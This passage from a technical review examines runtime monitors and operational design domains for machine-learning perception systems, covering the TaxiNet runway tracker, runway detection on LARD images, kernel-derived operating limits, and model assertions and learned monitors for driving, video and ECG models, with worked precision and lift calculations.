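Engineers can also leave the network as it is and restrict its use. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes how this was done at NASA's Ames Research Center for a similar tracker with a camera on the right wing. Its designers had trained the network only on images taken at 9 a.m. Performance was satisfactory in the morning, improved around noon and dropped after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's shadow lay on the runway. A monitor that rejected every hour unlike the training data would have rejected the hours around noon, when the tracker performed best.

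He and Schumann turned the result into a hand-written rule that the system may operate only between 9:00 and 14:30. Other rules limit how blurred the image may be, or forbid the aircraft from pointing right for long when it is already near the right edge. Some rules come from conventional hazard analysis and others from the simulated runs. The monitor ignores short, infrequent breaches because it would otherwise raise too many false alarms. When it raises an alarm, it can switch to a second network or to a simpler fallback that engineers have verified.

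The second network is useful because the two fail in different places. He and Schumann simulated a speck of dirt on the lens and moved it around the image. The first network did very well overall but failed when the dirt covered certain spots. The second was worse overall but less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor switches to it when it detects dirt in one of those spots. Other rules choose between the networks by the estimated cross-track error, because the first has a small bias on one side of the centreline and the second makes large errors far out on the other side.

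The clock rule is easy to check, but the time of day is only correlated with the real cause, the aircraft's shadow in the camera's view. The shadow falls ahead of the aircraft when the sun is behind it, so an aircraft taxiing in the opposite direction would have its shadow in view at a different time of day. The season also matters, and on an overcast afternoon the rule stops a system that might work. A rule based on the sun's position, the aircraft's heading and the cloud cover would be closer to the cause and carry over better to other runways.

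Fremont and colleagues did not score any rules, but their results allow a rough estimate for the rule "hand over control between 1,350 and 1,500 m". Starting positions were spread evenly over 2,000 m, so about 7.5% of runs began in that stretch, and the typical run there left the runway. If half of them did, the rule would have a precision of 50% for runway departures, which occurred in 9.1% of all runs. Its lift would be about 5.5, and it would catch about 40% of departures while flagging 7.5% of runs. TaxiNet breached the 1.5 m requirement in 44.8% of runs, so even a rule that predicted those breaches with perfect precision would have a lift of only 1/0.448, or about 2.2.

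### Learning the limits from simulated runs

The conditions under which TaxiNet can be trusted are its operational design domain, which nobody could write down in advance. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) used VerifAI to learn this domain from simulated runs. The result was a monitor that decides when to hand control from TaxiNet to a human. In the simulator, a simple program took the human's place.

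Torfah and colleagues began with what an aircraft can observe. A simulator has exact values for everything in the scene, but a monitor can use only information that is available during operation and reliable in the current conditions. They recommend using weather and time of day, and suggest leaving out the camera images and the network's own estimates. Tesla's visibility monitor is camera-based, contrary to this advice.

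Next they cut each run into short segments and labelled each segment by what happened afterwards, using a requirement of 2.5 m instead of 1.5 m. The software skipped the five time steps after a segment and checked the next ten. The segment counted as safe if the aircraft met the requirement in at least eight of those ten, so that a brief wobble did not count as a failure.

The researchers fitted a decision tree to 500 labelled runs. The tree classifies each run through a series of simple questions, such as whether it is past noon and whether the sky is clear. It has to generalise to conditions the runs did not cover. Even a coarse division into 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 levels of rain and 8 starting positions gives 3,072 combinations, and 500 runs can cover at most a sixth of them. People can read the tree and compare it with what they know about the system.

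The first monitor used only the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position and heading. It raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather, and far fewer on very cloudy afternoons. The learning method had found the conditions that produce the shadow, although none of its inputs recorded shadows.

But even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where a long band of black skid marks covers the white centreline. Torfah and colleagues added skid marks to the monitor's inputs and lengthened the segments from one time step to ten. The new monitor raised an alarm after ten steps on the marks, the stand-in for the human steered back to the centre, and TaxiNet took over again once the aircraft had passed them.

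The 2020 team had dropped tyre marks from its search because their effect was negligible. The two results are compatible, since a mark superimposed on the runway disturbs the image much less than a band of rubber that hides the line. "Tyre marks" was too coarse a description because it covered both. An expert who rules out a feature after one test may have tested only its mild form.

The simulator could supply the location of skid marks, but a real aircraft would need an up-to-date survey of the runway or another sensor to locate them. With a survey, the monitor could warn the crew before the aircraft reached the marks instead of ten steps after.

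### How early the alarm comes

The five skipped steps are the monitor's intended warning time, during which somebody else has to take control. Whether that is long enough depends on the length of a step and how quickly the aircraft drifts. At speed v and heading error θ, the aircraft moves sideways at v × sin θ. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* uses this relation with a taxi speed of 5 m/s. At that speed, an aircraft pointing 10° off the runway's direction drifts sideways at about 0.87 m/s and goes from the centreline to the 2.5 m limit in 2.9 seconds. At 25 knots, the speed in the 2024 hazard analysis, it takes 1.1 seconds. Five one-second steps would be enough warning for an automatic fallback in both cases, but a person who was looking elsewhere might need longer.

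### Errors and counterexamples

Torfah and colleagues accept that a learned monitor will raise some false alarms and miss some dangerous cases. They weighted the learning so that the monitor missed fewer cases in which the aircraft left the runway but raised more false alarms. They also warn against raising so many alarms that people ignore them. They do not report a false-alarm rate or a recall for either TaxiNet monitor, and their evidence that the monitors help is a set of example runs in which the aircraft stays closer to the line.

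Fresh simulated runs would provide the missing figures. If a tester compares the monitor's verdicts with the outcomes of n new, independent runs, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs needed to measure its error rate to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

A margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires 738 runs. The guarantee applies only to the distribution of conditions that the Scenic program generates. It does not cover how well X-Plane's pictures match a real runway.

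Engineers can also use the monitor's mistakes to improve it. Torfah and colleagues outline a loop in which VerifAI runs the system with and without a candidate monitor and looks for counterexamples, which are missed failures and needless alarms. These cases help refine the monitor, and the search repeats. Domain knowledge can supply the monitor's form, such as comparing some combination of forward speed and estimated cross-track error with a threshold, and the loop then finds the combination and the threshold. Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, pursued this kind of refinement for an automated-driving system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise recommends setting alarm thresholds by testing around known failures, because a formal specification alone does not supply them.

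A later monitor from Torfah's group chooses among several controllers. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, assume that each driving network has its own strengths, such as rain or a certain time of day. For each network c, they estimate the probability of breaking the safety requirement in conditions x as

P(failure) = σ(θ_c · x),

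where θ_c is a list of learned weights, one for each condition, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The monitor picks the network with the lowest estimate, or a fail-safe controller if it can trust none of them. In two simulated driving scenarios, this improved both safety and performance over methods that ignore the conditions.

Someone still has to choose suitable conditions for the formula. If it takes the hour as a single number, the estimated risk can only rise or only fall over the day. TaxiNet failed in the early morning, worked in the late morning and failed again on clear afternoons, so a monitor of this kind would need inputs such as "dim light" and "own shadow in view".

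## Runway detection: three kinds of monitor compared

A camera that guides a landing has to find the runway from several kilometres away, when the runway may be less than ten pixels wide in the image. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, an error of more than two pixels in locating the runway's corners can throw off the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. In April 2026, Dario and colleagues compared the three kinds of monitor on the first step of this task, drawing a box around the runway. The monitors check for different things: operating conditions (ODD), unfamiliar images (OOD) and problems in the model itself (OMS).

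### The detector and its failures

The images come from LARD, a public collection of runway images taken on approach. Dario and colleagues first wrote an operational design domain (ODD). It requires a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, clear weather, good light, and an aircraft inside the "landing cone" of exactly one runway. The cone limits six quantities. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and no more than 4° to either side of the approach path.

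Only 64% of LARD's 12,212 synthetic training images lay inside the cone, although the collection was made for this task. The researchers discarded the rest and trained on 6,410 images of 22 runways, keeping 1,458 images of five other runways for tuning. They used different runways for tuning because images of the same runway are so alike that including them in both groups would have made the network seem better than it was.

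The detector is YOLOv5-n, a small, fast version of a common object-detection network. In most applications, a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5, but Dario and colleagues required 0.7. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. At 0.7, a box of the right size fails if it is shifted sideways by 18% of its width. An image counts as a failure if the detector misses the runway or draws a box that matches no runway. The detector failed on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images of 79 new runways.

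### Building the monitors

The ODD monitor rejects any image taken outside the landing cone. It uses the aircraft's position and attitude, which satellite navigation and motion sensors would supply in flight. It doesn't check the weather or the light, because LARD doesn't record the weather.

The OOD monitor reduces each picture to four numbers: its brightness, its colour saturation, its entropy (how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges in it. The monitor rejects a picture if any of these numbers falls in the extremes of its distribution over the training images, such as the outermost 1%.

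The OMS monitor checks the values in the detector's last layer. Before use, it records these values for every box the detector draws correctly on the training images, sorts them into groups, and stores each group's range. In use, it raises an alarm when the values for a new box fall outside all of the stored ranges.

The first two monitors run before the detector and the OMS monitor runs after it. An image has to pass all the monitors in use.

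### Failures caught and usable images lost

The scores come from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). *Safety gain* is the share of all images on which the detector fails and the monitor raises an alarm. *Residual hazard* is the share on which the detector fails and the monitor raises no alarm. *Availability cost* is the share on which the detector is right but the monitor raises an alarm. Gain and hazard add up to the detector's failure rate, so recall is the gain divided by that rate. Precision is the gain divided by the sum of gain and cost. The last column of the table gives the lift, calculated from the published scores using these relations.

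| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 1.1 |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 1.1 |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 1.9 |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 1.0 |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 1.3 |
| OOD + OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 1.3 |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 1.2 |

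Together, the monitors caught 48% of the failures and rejected 39% of the usable images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the resulting availability is too low for a safety-critical system.

A more serious problem is that only the OMS monitor was clearly better than rejecting images at random. The ODD monitor rejected 20.5% of the images and caught 22.8% of the failures, a difference that chance could explain, and the same is true of the OOD monitor. The detector still failed on 17.7% of the images that passed all three monitors. The OMS monitor alone brought the failure rate down to 18.1%, and it rejected about a tenth of the images, compared with two fifths for the three monitors together.

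In this test the detector worked about as well outside the landing cone as inside it, so being outside the cone was a poor predictor of failure. The cone may still be a sensible limit, since there are other reasons not to land from far outside it.

### Failures that only one monitor caught

The three monitors combined caught failures on 9.7% of the images. The OOD and OMS monitors together caught failures on 7.1%, so only the ODD monitor caught the other 2.6%. By the same subtraction, only the OOD monitor caught 2.3%, and only the OMS monitor caught another 2.3%. The remaining 2.5% set off at least two monitors. About three quarters of the caught failures therefore set off only one monitor.

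Dario and colleagues take the gain from combining monitors as evidence that they complement each other. The alarms seldom coincide because the monitors use different information. The ODD monitor does not use the image, the OOD monitor has no information about the aircraft's position or the detector's output, and the OMS monitor uses only values inside the detector. However, monitors that rejected images at random would also seldom reject the same ones, so a small overlap is useful only if each monitor also has some lift.

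### An empty answer

A simpler check, which the experiment did not test, is to flag any image where the detector draws no box. Every test image contains exactly one runway. The detector found 78.1% of the runways, and 86.9% of its boxes were correct, so it drew about 0.781/0.869 = 0.90 boxes per image. At least 10% of the images therefore had no box, which is about half of the failures. This estimate is rough because the published scores are not fully consistent. Missing 21.9% of the runways should give a failure rate of at least 21.9%, but the reported rate is 20.2%.

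The OMS monitor examines the values behind each box, so it can't assess an image with no boxes. A hand-written rule could cover that case by rejecting any image in which the detector doesn't draw exactly one box. On this test set, the rule would catch about as many failures as the three monitors together and would never reject a correct answer. It relies on domain knowledge already in the ODD, that an aircraft on approach has one runway in front of it. The rule can't catch a single box in the wrong place, which is arguably more dangerous than a missing box because a landing system can easily detect that it has received no answer.

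A newer OMS monitor checks the network's internal values for signs of a runway. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance* describes a different kind of network, trained to locate runway corners, and breaks its internal values down into 512 recurring patterns. The images came from two simulators and two satellite sources. The paper classes patterns that behave the same way across all four sources as "content", such as a runway edge, and the rest as "style", such as haze or colour. The monitor uses 34 of the patterns, mostly content, to judge whether the network has found enough of a runway to be trusted. On an artificial test set, it ranked an out-of-scope image above an acceptable one 96% of the time. Dario and colleagues measured success against the detector's actual errors, so the two results are not directly comparable.

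### Damaged pictures

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged the test images in five ways, each at three strengths, but left the position data unchanged. The ODD monitor's output would therefore have been the same as before, so they tested only the other two monitors. The table shows four of the fifteen cases, with the published scores converted into shares of the failures and of the correct answers.

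| Damage | Detector fails | OOD: failures caught | OOD: correct answers rejected | OMS: failures caught | OMS: correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, strong | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Noise, mild | 32% | 100% | nearly 100% | 12% | 17% |
| Noise, strong | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |

Under strong fog or any of the noise, the OOD monitor rejected nearly everything. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such damage is rare. In fog, these rejections also help enforce the written ODD's requirement of clear weather, which the ODD monitor could not check.

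Frosted blur nearly doubled the runway detector's failure rate, but at medium strength the OOD monitor rejected 19.4% of the pictures, almost the same share as before the blur was added. The blur evidently changes the picture without producing extreme values in any of the four properties the monitor measures. Because people chose those properties, a monitor fitted to data can also leave out ones that matter.

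In strong noise, an OMS alarm meant the detector was probably right. A likely reason is that noise often keeps the detector from drawing any box. Dario and colleagues recommend first using an OOD monitor to remove clearly abnormal pictures, then using the OMS monitor on the rest.

### Operating conditions derived from records

More than a third of LARD's training images fell outside the limits that Dario and colleagues wrote. Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues propose deriving such limits from recorded data instead, in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026).

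Each recorded condition becomes a point, with one coordinate for each measured quantity, such as altitude or speed. The software places a *kernel* around every point. This is a function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For a single quantity x and a recorded value xᵢ, the local score is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²),

where σᵢ sets the kernel's width. The software sets the widths from the distances between neighbouring points. Points with close neighbours get wider kernels, on the assumption that a crowded area is more likely to belong to the ODD than an isolated outlier.

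The combined score is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

The combined score is high if x lies close to one recorded point or fairly close to several. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold, ζ.

If some records describe conditions known to be bad, the software sets a cap on the score at those points. It takes the highest-scoring point above the cap, shrinks the kernel that contributes most to that score, and repeats until every known bad point is under the cap. Christensen and colleagues prove that this process always ends.

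### An example with two landings

Suppose an automatic landing system has two safe landings on record, in crosswinds of 10 and 14 knots. Both kernels have a width of 2 knots, and the threshold is 0.5. A crosswind of 12 knots is 2 knots from each record, so each local score is exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61. The combined score is 1 − 0.39² ≈ 0.85, which is above the threshold, so a 12-knot crosswind is inside the ODD. The combined score falls to 0.5 at about 16.4 knots, which is the ODD's upper limit.

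The system then fails in a crosswind of 16 knots, where the combined score is 0.61. If the cap for bad points is 0.2, the software has to shrink the kernel at 14 knots. Halving σ² once lowers the score at 16 knots to 0.37, and halving it again lowers the score to 0.14. The upper limit is now about 15.2 knots.

A crosswind of 5 knots gets a score of only 0.04, so the system may not land in it. Any pilot knows that a lighter crosswind is easier, but the formula measures only the distance to the nearest records.

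### Synthetic and aviation tests

Christensen and colleagues first tried the method on artificial domains whose true boundaries they knew, such as a square with a corner cut off. They measured how well the combined score ranked points inside the domain above points outside it, on a scale where perfect ranking scores 1 and random ranking about 0.19. The result was 0.73 with five recorded points, 0.95 with 50 and 0.999 with 10,000. A standard statistical model, the Gaussian mixture, ranked the points slightly better than the kernel method on all five shapes where the team compared them. The kernel method is attractive for certification mainly because the same records always produce the same domain, whatever order they arrive in.

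The combined score can also be high when no single record is close. For example, 100 distant points that each contribute a local score of 0.01 give a combined score of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. With fixed kernel widths, adding records made the square's boundary spread outwards. Christensen and colleagues later introduced widths that shrink as the data become denser. In a test with five quantities, a threshold of 0.5 still accepted 86% of the points outside the true domain.

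The revised method therefore sets the threshold from records held back for this purpose, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of future conditions like those on record. This guarantee does not limit how many outside points the method wrongly accepts, but with thresholds set this way, the method excluded at least 93% of outside points in three artificial domains, including the one with five quantities.

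The aviation tests used two experimental collision-avoidance systems, one that tells a pilot to climb or descend and one that tells a pilot to turn. Earlier work had fixed the range of each input, so the true domain was known. For the vertical system, the software built its domain from 622,110 recorded states. Nearly every test condition it accepted was inside the true domain, but it accepted only 63% of the test conditions in that domain. For the horizontal system, with 385,925 records, it accepted 66%. Both percentages are for the most lenient threshold tested, and stricter thresholds excluded more.

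More records of the same kind did not help, because the recorded flights never entered the missing parts of the domain. Two random selections of 5,000 records gave almost the same result for the vertical system as the full set. The test conditions were spread over the whole domain, so a system in ordinary traffic might enter fewer of the missing parts, but a collision-avoidance system is needed most in unusual encounters.

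These tests measured agreement with a list of permitted ranges. They did not measure whether the collision-avoidance networks gave good advice inside them.

### What people still decide

Somebody had already chosen which quantities to record before the method was applied, although the paper's January version presented it as a way to find how conditions depend on one another "without expert knowledge". If a landing system fails on wet runways and nobody recorded whether the runway was wet, a safe landing on a dry runway will place the same kernel as one on a wet runway.

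People also decide how to turn each quantity into a number. The horizontal system uses the direction of the other aircraft, measured from −180° to 180°. Directions of −179° and 179° are 2° apart, but the kernels treat them as 358° apart. The systems' previous advice is a category, but the software treats the difference between two categories' code numbers as a distance.

The bad points need labels as well. In one test, Christensen and colleagues themselves marked as bad every encounter with no more than 300 feet of vertical separation and no more than 8 seconds left before the closest approach. The method wrongly accepted 4.2% of new points in this region without labelled examples from it, and 0.55% with them. A simpler method, which draws the smallest convex boundary around all the records, accepted 55%. Most of the improvement over the simpler method therefore came from detecting the gap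 in the records, and the labels removed most of the remaining errors.

A dangerous condition stays inside the ODD if it was recorded but never labelled as bad. The local score of a recorded point is 1 at that point, which makes the combined score 1 whatever the threshold. If an aircraft got through a recorded hazardous approach by luck, the software will classify similar conditions as acceptable. Torfah and colleagues' monitor for TaxiNet avoids this problem because it learned from runs labelled by their outcome.

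The revised paper claims more modestly that the results can direct experts' attention but cannot replace their review. For example, if the kernel method were applied to LARD as published, it would draw the ODD around all 12,212 training images, including the 4,344 that Dario and colleagues removed. Someone who knows how aircraft land would still have to decide whether those images show approaches the system should handle.

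## Video, driving and heart-rhythm models: short checks written by experts

The rule that a landing camera should find exactly one runway can be checked from the detector's output alone, without knowing the weather or the aircraft's position. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) call such a check a *model assertion* in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*. It is a small function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns 0 if nothing looks wrong and a higher number if the result is implausible. Programmers have put similar checks into ordinary software since the 1940s.

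Kang and colleagues got their ideas from groups that worked with the models and kept seeing the same mistakes. These groups included a laboratory that analyses television news, a self-driving car company and medical researchers.

### Three implausible results

Many video systems use a detector that was trained on still photographs and processes each frame separately. The detector can find a car in one frame, miss it in the next and find it again in the one after, even though the car never left the street. The "flicker" check flags any object that appears, disappears and reappears within T seconds, a limit the developer sets. It allows a single appearance or disappearance, because cars do drive in and out of view.

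The flicker check has to establish that boxes in neighbouring frames show the same car. Software does this by giving each new box an identifier and carrying it forward for as long as the box persists, which works only if the frames are close together in time. Kang and colleagues left the check out of their driving test because the recordings, from the public NuScenes collection, had only two frames a second.

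Detectors still flicker, and *Albireo* (2026), which describes a video system for small devices, includes a hand-written rule to repair this. When a confirmed object suddenly has no box, the system keeps the object in place if its last real detection had a confidence of at least 0.5. It does this for at most two frames in a row, so that an object that has really gone does not linger. This limit has to suit the camera's frame rate, because two frames last less than a tenth of a second at 30 frames a second but a full second at NuScenes's rate.

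The second check compares detections from two sensors that many self-driving cars carry, a camera and a laser scanner, each with its own detector. It projects the laser detector's boxes onto the camera picture and counts those that overlap no camera box. Kang and colleagues' simple example doesn't count camera boxes that overlap no laser box, so a developer who cares about both kinds of disagreement has to add that count.

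When the sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. More checks can narrow it down. Suppose a car compares its camera, laser scanner and radar in pairs, and only the laser scanner and radar agree. Either the camera is wrong, or the other two are both wrong in the same way. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, automate this reasoning. Engineers list the checks and the components each one involves, and an algorithm finds the smallest set of faults that explains the results (here, the camera alone). In a driving simulator, monitors built this way typically took less than five milliseconds to run and could give enough warning to stop the car before a crash.

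The third check concerns atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that doctors diagnose from an electrocardiogram (ECG). European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal for the diagnosis, but medical researchers had noticed a network's labels switching back and forth much faster. The check fires if the label changes from A to B and back to A within 30 seconds, a threshold that a programmer would have had no reason to choose without medical advice. For example, it fires if the network switches from normal rhythm to atrial fibrillation at 12 seconds and back to normal at 20, but not if the fibrillation label lasts until 50 seconds.

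### How often the alarms were right

Kang and colleagues tested six checks by drawing 50 alarms at random from each and looking at whether the model was wrong. The line counts in the table include helper functions, such as one that measures how much two boxes overlap.

| Check | Fires when | Lines of code | Alarms that were model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | A face's identity, gender or hair colour changes within a scene | 39 | 100% |
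| ECG | The rhythm label switches and returns within 30 seconds | 50 | 100% |
| Flicker | An object vanishes and soon returns | 60 | 96% |
| Appear | An object shows up only briefly | 35 | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 28 | 100% |
| Agree | Laser and camera boxes do not match | 28 | 98% |

The 2 remaining flicker alarms and the 6 remaining "appear" alarms also pointed to real errors, but in the software that links boxes between frames rather than in the detector.

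Even if all 50 alarms checked were correct, the true precision could still be as low as about 94%, by the rule of three. Errors were also common in these tests, which makes high precision easier to reach. The news laboratory supplied 50 hours of footage it already knew was problematic. In the driving test, the camera detector scored 10.6 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure before retraining. With a better model, a larger share of the alarms would probably come from unusual but real events, such as a car that passes behind a lorry and reappears half a second later.

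The checks also caught errors that a confidence threshold would have missed. Kang and colleagues took the errors found by the three video checks and ranked them by the detector's confidence. Some were at the 94th percentile, with higher scores than most of the detector's correct boxes. A monitor that flagged low-confidence boxes would have had to flag nearly every box to catch them. A missing car has no confidence score, so for flicker the researchers used the average score of the boxes just before and after the gap.

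### Consistent mistakes

Kang and colleagues examined only cases that had raised an alarm, so they measured precision but not recall. The flicker check can't catch a car that the detector misses in every frame, or one that disappears for longer than T. Comparing the camera with the laser scanner won't reveal a pedestrian that both miss. A heart-rhythm network that gives a whole recording the same wrong label never triggers the 30-second rule.

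The only figure resembling recall comes from a test on human labels. Scale AI, a commercial service, labelled the vehicles in 1,000 random video frames. The researchers checked all 469 boxes by hand and found 32 with the wrong type of vehicle. A check that each vehicle kept the same label from frame to frame caught 4 of these, or 12.5%. People make different mistakes from networks, so recall on a model's errors could be higher or lower.

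Even with low recall, the alarms can help improve a model. When a car flickers, software can estimate the missing box from the frames on either side and use it as a training example. Kang and colleagues retrained the video detector on 1,000 frames, of which 750 had triggered the flicker check, without any new human labels. Its accuracy score rose from 34.4 to 49.9. The heart-rhythm network improved less, from 70.7% to 72.1% correct. Fewer alarms alone would not have shown this progress, because a detector that stopped finding the flickering cars altogether would also raise fewer alarms.

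### Replacing fixed limits with fitted distributions

Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) report in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* that hand-written checks were difficult to use at a large self-driving car development centre. Users had to write a program for each type of error and invent a score for its severity. The scores mattered because the centre's auditors could not review everything and needed to see the most likely errors first.

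The team's newer system, Fixy, needs only a measurable property from the user, such as the volume of a box or the speed of an object. It learns which values are normal from data people have already labelled. By default it places a kernel on each recorded value, much as Christensen and colleagues did for operating conditions. The user doesn't have to choose a speed limit, because the labelled data contain many cars at 30 mph and none at 300. Each property took fewer than six lines of code.

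Fixy follows an object through successive frames and gives the whole track a score,

score = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

where each p measures how usual one observed value is. The paper's example is a truck that a model detected in two frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 m³ and a speed of 2 m/s. If the corresponding values of p are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the score is −1.17. The number means little alone, and Fixy uses it only to rank tracks against one another.

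Fixy ranks tracks by plausibility, and the user decides which end of the ranking is suspicious. Plausible tracks with no human label may be objects that labellers overlooked, because if a model detects a truck steadily, at a believable size and speed, the truck is probably there. Implausible tracks may be the model's own errors.

In the search for overlooked objects, Kang and colleagues checked the top ten suggestions for each scene. On a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, 69% of Fixy's suggestions were real omissions, compared with 39% for a hand-written consistency check whose alarms they ranked by model confidence. On the centre's own data the gap was much smaller, at 76% to 71%. The Lyft figures cover only the 32 of 46 scenes in which the researchers had found errors, so both methods would be less precise across all 46.

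This time the researchers also measured recall, but only on one 15-second scene. They searched it exhaustively and found 24 objects that the labellers had missed entirely. Fixy's top ten suggestions for each type of object included 18 of them, or 75%.

A further experiment confirmed that the 2020 checks missed some errors. Kang and colleagues removed every model error that the flicker, appear and multibox checks could find in five Lyft scenes, then ran Fixy on the rest. Of its top ten suggestions per scene, 82% were real errors, compared with 42% when they instead picked boxes with uncertain confidence scores. The model's confidence in some of these errors was as high as 95%. In one, the model detected a truck in every frame, so the flicker check could not catch the error, but the boxes changed between frames in a way that real trucks do not.

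People still have to list the properties Fixy uses, decide when two boxes show the same object (by default, when their overlap exceeds 0.5), and choose which tracks to ignore, such as those with only one or two observations. An error that affects none of the listed properties will not stand out. Fixy works on recordings and can use later frames to judge earlier ones, so it helps auditors choose what to review but is not designed to give warnings while a car is moving.

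### Predicting missed people

If a detector never draws a box around a pedestrian, a check on box size or speed cannot catch the error. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) therefore trained a monitor to recognise images in which a detector is likely to miss someone.

They ran YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on about 64,000 photographs of people and compared its results with boxes drawn by human annotators. An image counted as unsafe if the detector missed at least one person. The monitor condenses YOLOv8's internal values into a list of 64 numbers, a. It produces a second list, b, from the output of DINO, a general vision model that learned from unlabelled images. Treating both lists as directions in space, it calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

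s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The result, s, is 1 if the two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Training raises s for safe images and lowers it for unsafe ones. The trained monitor accepts an image if s is above 0.843, which means the angle is less than about 33°. Two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always nearly at right angles to each other, so s is close to 0. Zimmermann and colleagues chose this design partly so that meaningless input would raise an alarm by default.

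They set the threshold so that the monitor would reject 5% of safe images. In the images it accepted, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people, compared with 64.3% across all images. The monitor raises this rate only by rejecting images, which a fallback then has to handle.

Three methods that look for unfamiliar images brought the figure to only about 65%, hardly better than rejecting images at random. This agrees with Guérin and colleagues' argument that unfamiliarity and failure differ. But those methods learned only from safe images, whereas the new monitor also learned from failures. An ordinary classifier that uses the same labels and the same two models is a fairer comparison, and it reached 83.7%, so the angle adds less than one percentage point. A set of classifiers using only DINO's output reached 69.1%, so information from inside the detector matters much more than the angle.

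The monitor was far less useful on unfamiliar kinds of images. Across six kinds, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather, YOLOv8 found 29.1% of people without the monitor and 34.2% in the images that the monitor accepted. In bad weather, the figure rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and novel images, which contradicts its results.

People chose what this monitor protects and defined what counts as a miss, but they gave it no information about what causes misses, such as fog or crowds. Its alarms don't indicate a cause either. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is crude, because it treats an image as equally unsafe whether the miss is one face in a crowd or the only pedestrian on the road.

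The annotators' mistakes also affect the monitor. If an annotator and the detector overlook the same pedestrian, the image counts as safe, and the monitor learns to accept others like it. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) report that their monitor for driving images missed between 3% and 21% of the frames with errors, depending on the detector and the dataset. They attribute some of its false alarms to vehicles and a bicycle that the annotators had not labelled. However, the detector had found those objects, so the alarms were still unnecessary.

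### The cost of catching most misses

A newer monitor for driving has a much higher false-alarm rate. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, used NuScenes and a detector that works from laser data. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed any road user within 50 m ahead of the car and 5.5 m to either side, which happened in about 15% of the test frames. The monitor summarises the detector's internal values over four frames, or 1.5 seconds, because a detector's view often worsens gradually, for example as a parked van hides more and more of a cyclist.

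The table shows what it costs to catch a given share of the errors. The last two columns follow from the published rates.

| Errors caught (recall) | Correct frames flagged (false-alarm rate) | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% | 1.8 |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% | 1.5 |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% | 1.2 |

A car that handed over control at every alarm would be of little use at any of these settings. Yatbaz and colleagues describe the monitor as a lightweight supervisory signal and do not claim that it could ensure safety on its own. Using four frames instead of one helped only slightly, reducing the false-alarm rate at 80% recall from 53.5% to 50.2%.

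A monitor that raised an alarm when the detector's highest confidence score in a frame was low did worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because busy frames have more objects to miss but also more chances for one object to get a high score.

These precision figures are far below the 88–100% of the hand-written checks, but the tasks differ. The hand-written checks flag only a few glaring contradictions, and nobody knows what share of all errors those make up. The learned monitor must assess every frame, including those in which the detector's output looks normal.

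### Checks that stay in people's heads

Experts can write a useful check in an afternoon, but many never do. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven focus groups with 37 people who build or use such systems at six organisations. They worked in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail, so their habits may differ from those of carmakers or hospitals. The researchers relied on what participants said and did not inspect their monitoring tools.

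In two of the seven sessions, participants described expert knowledge that they had written as code. One check requires a customer's age to lie within a plausible range, such as 18 to 100. Another tracks the share of cases to which a model gives a positive answer. If that share suddenly jumps from its usual level of about 5% to 20%, the team knows something has changed. Unlike the flicker check, this rule can't identify which answers are wrong, and the model may be right if the customers have changed.

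In five sessions, teams relied on the knowledge of colleagues, who complained when they noticed odd results. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said. Teams also asked business analysts to explain sudden changes, because the analysts knew about marketing campaigns or supply problems that no monitoring system recorded.

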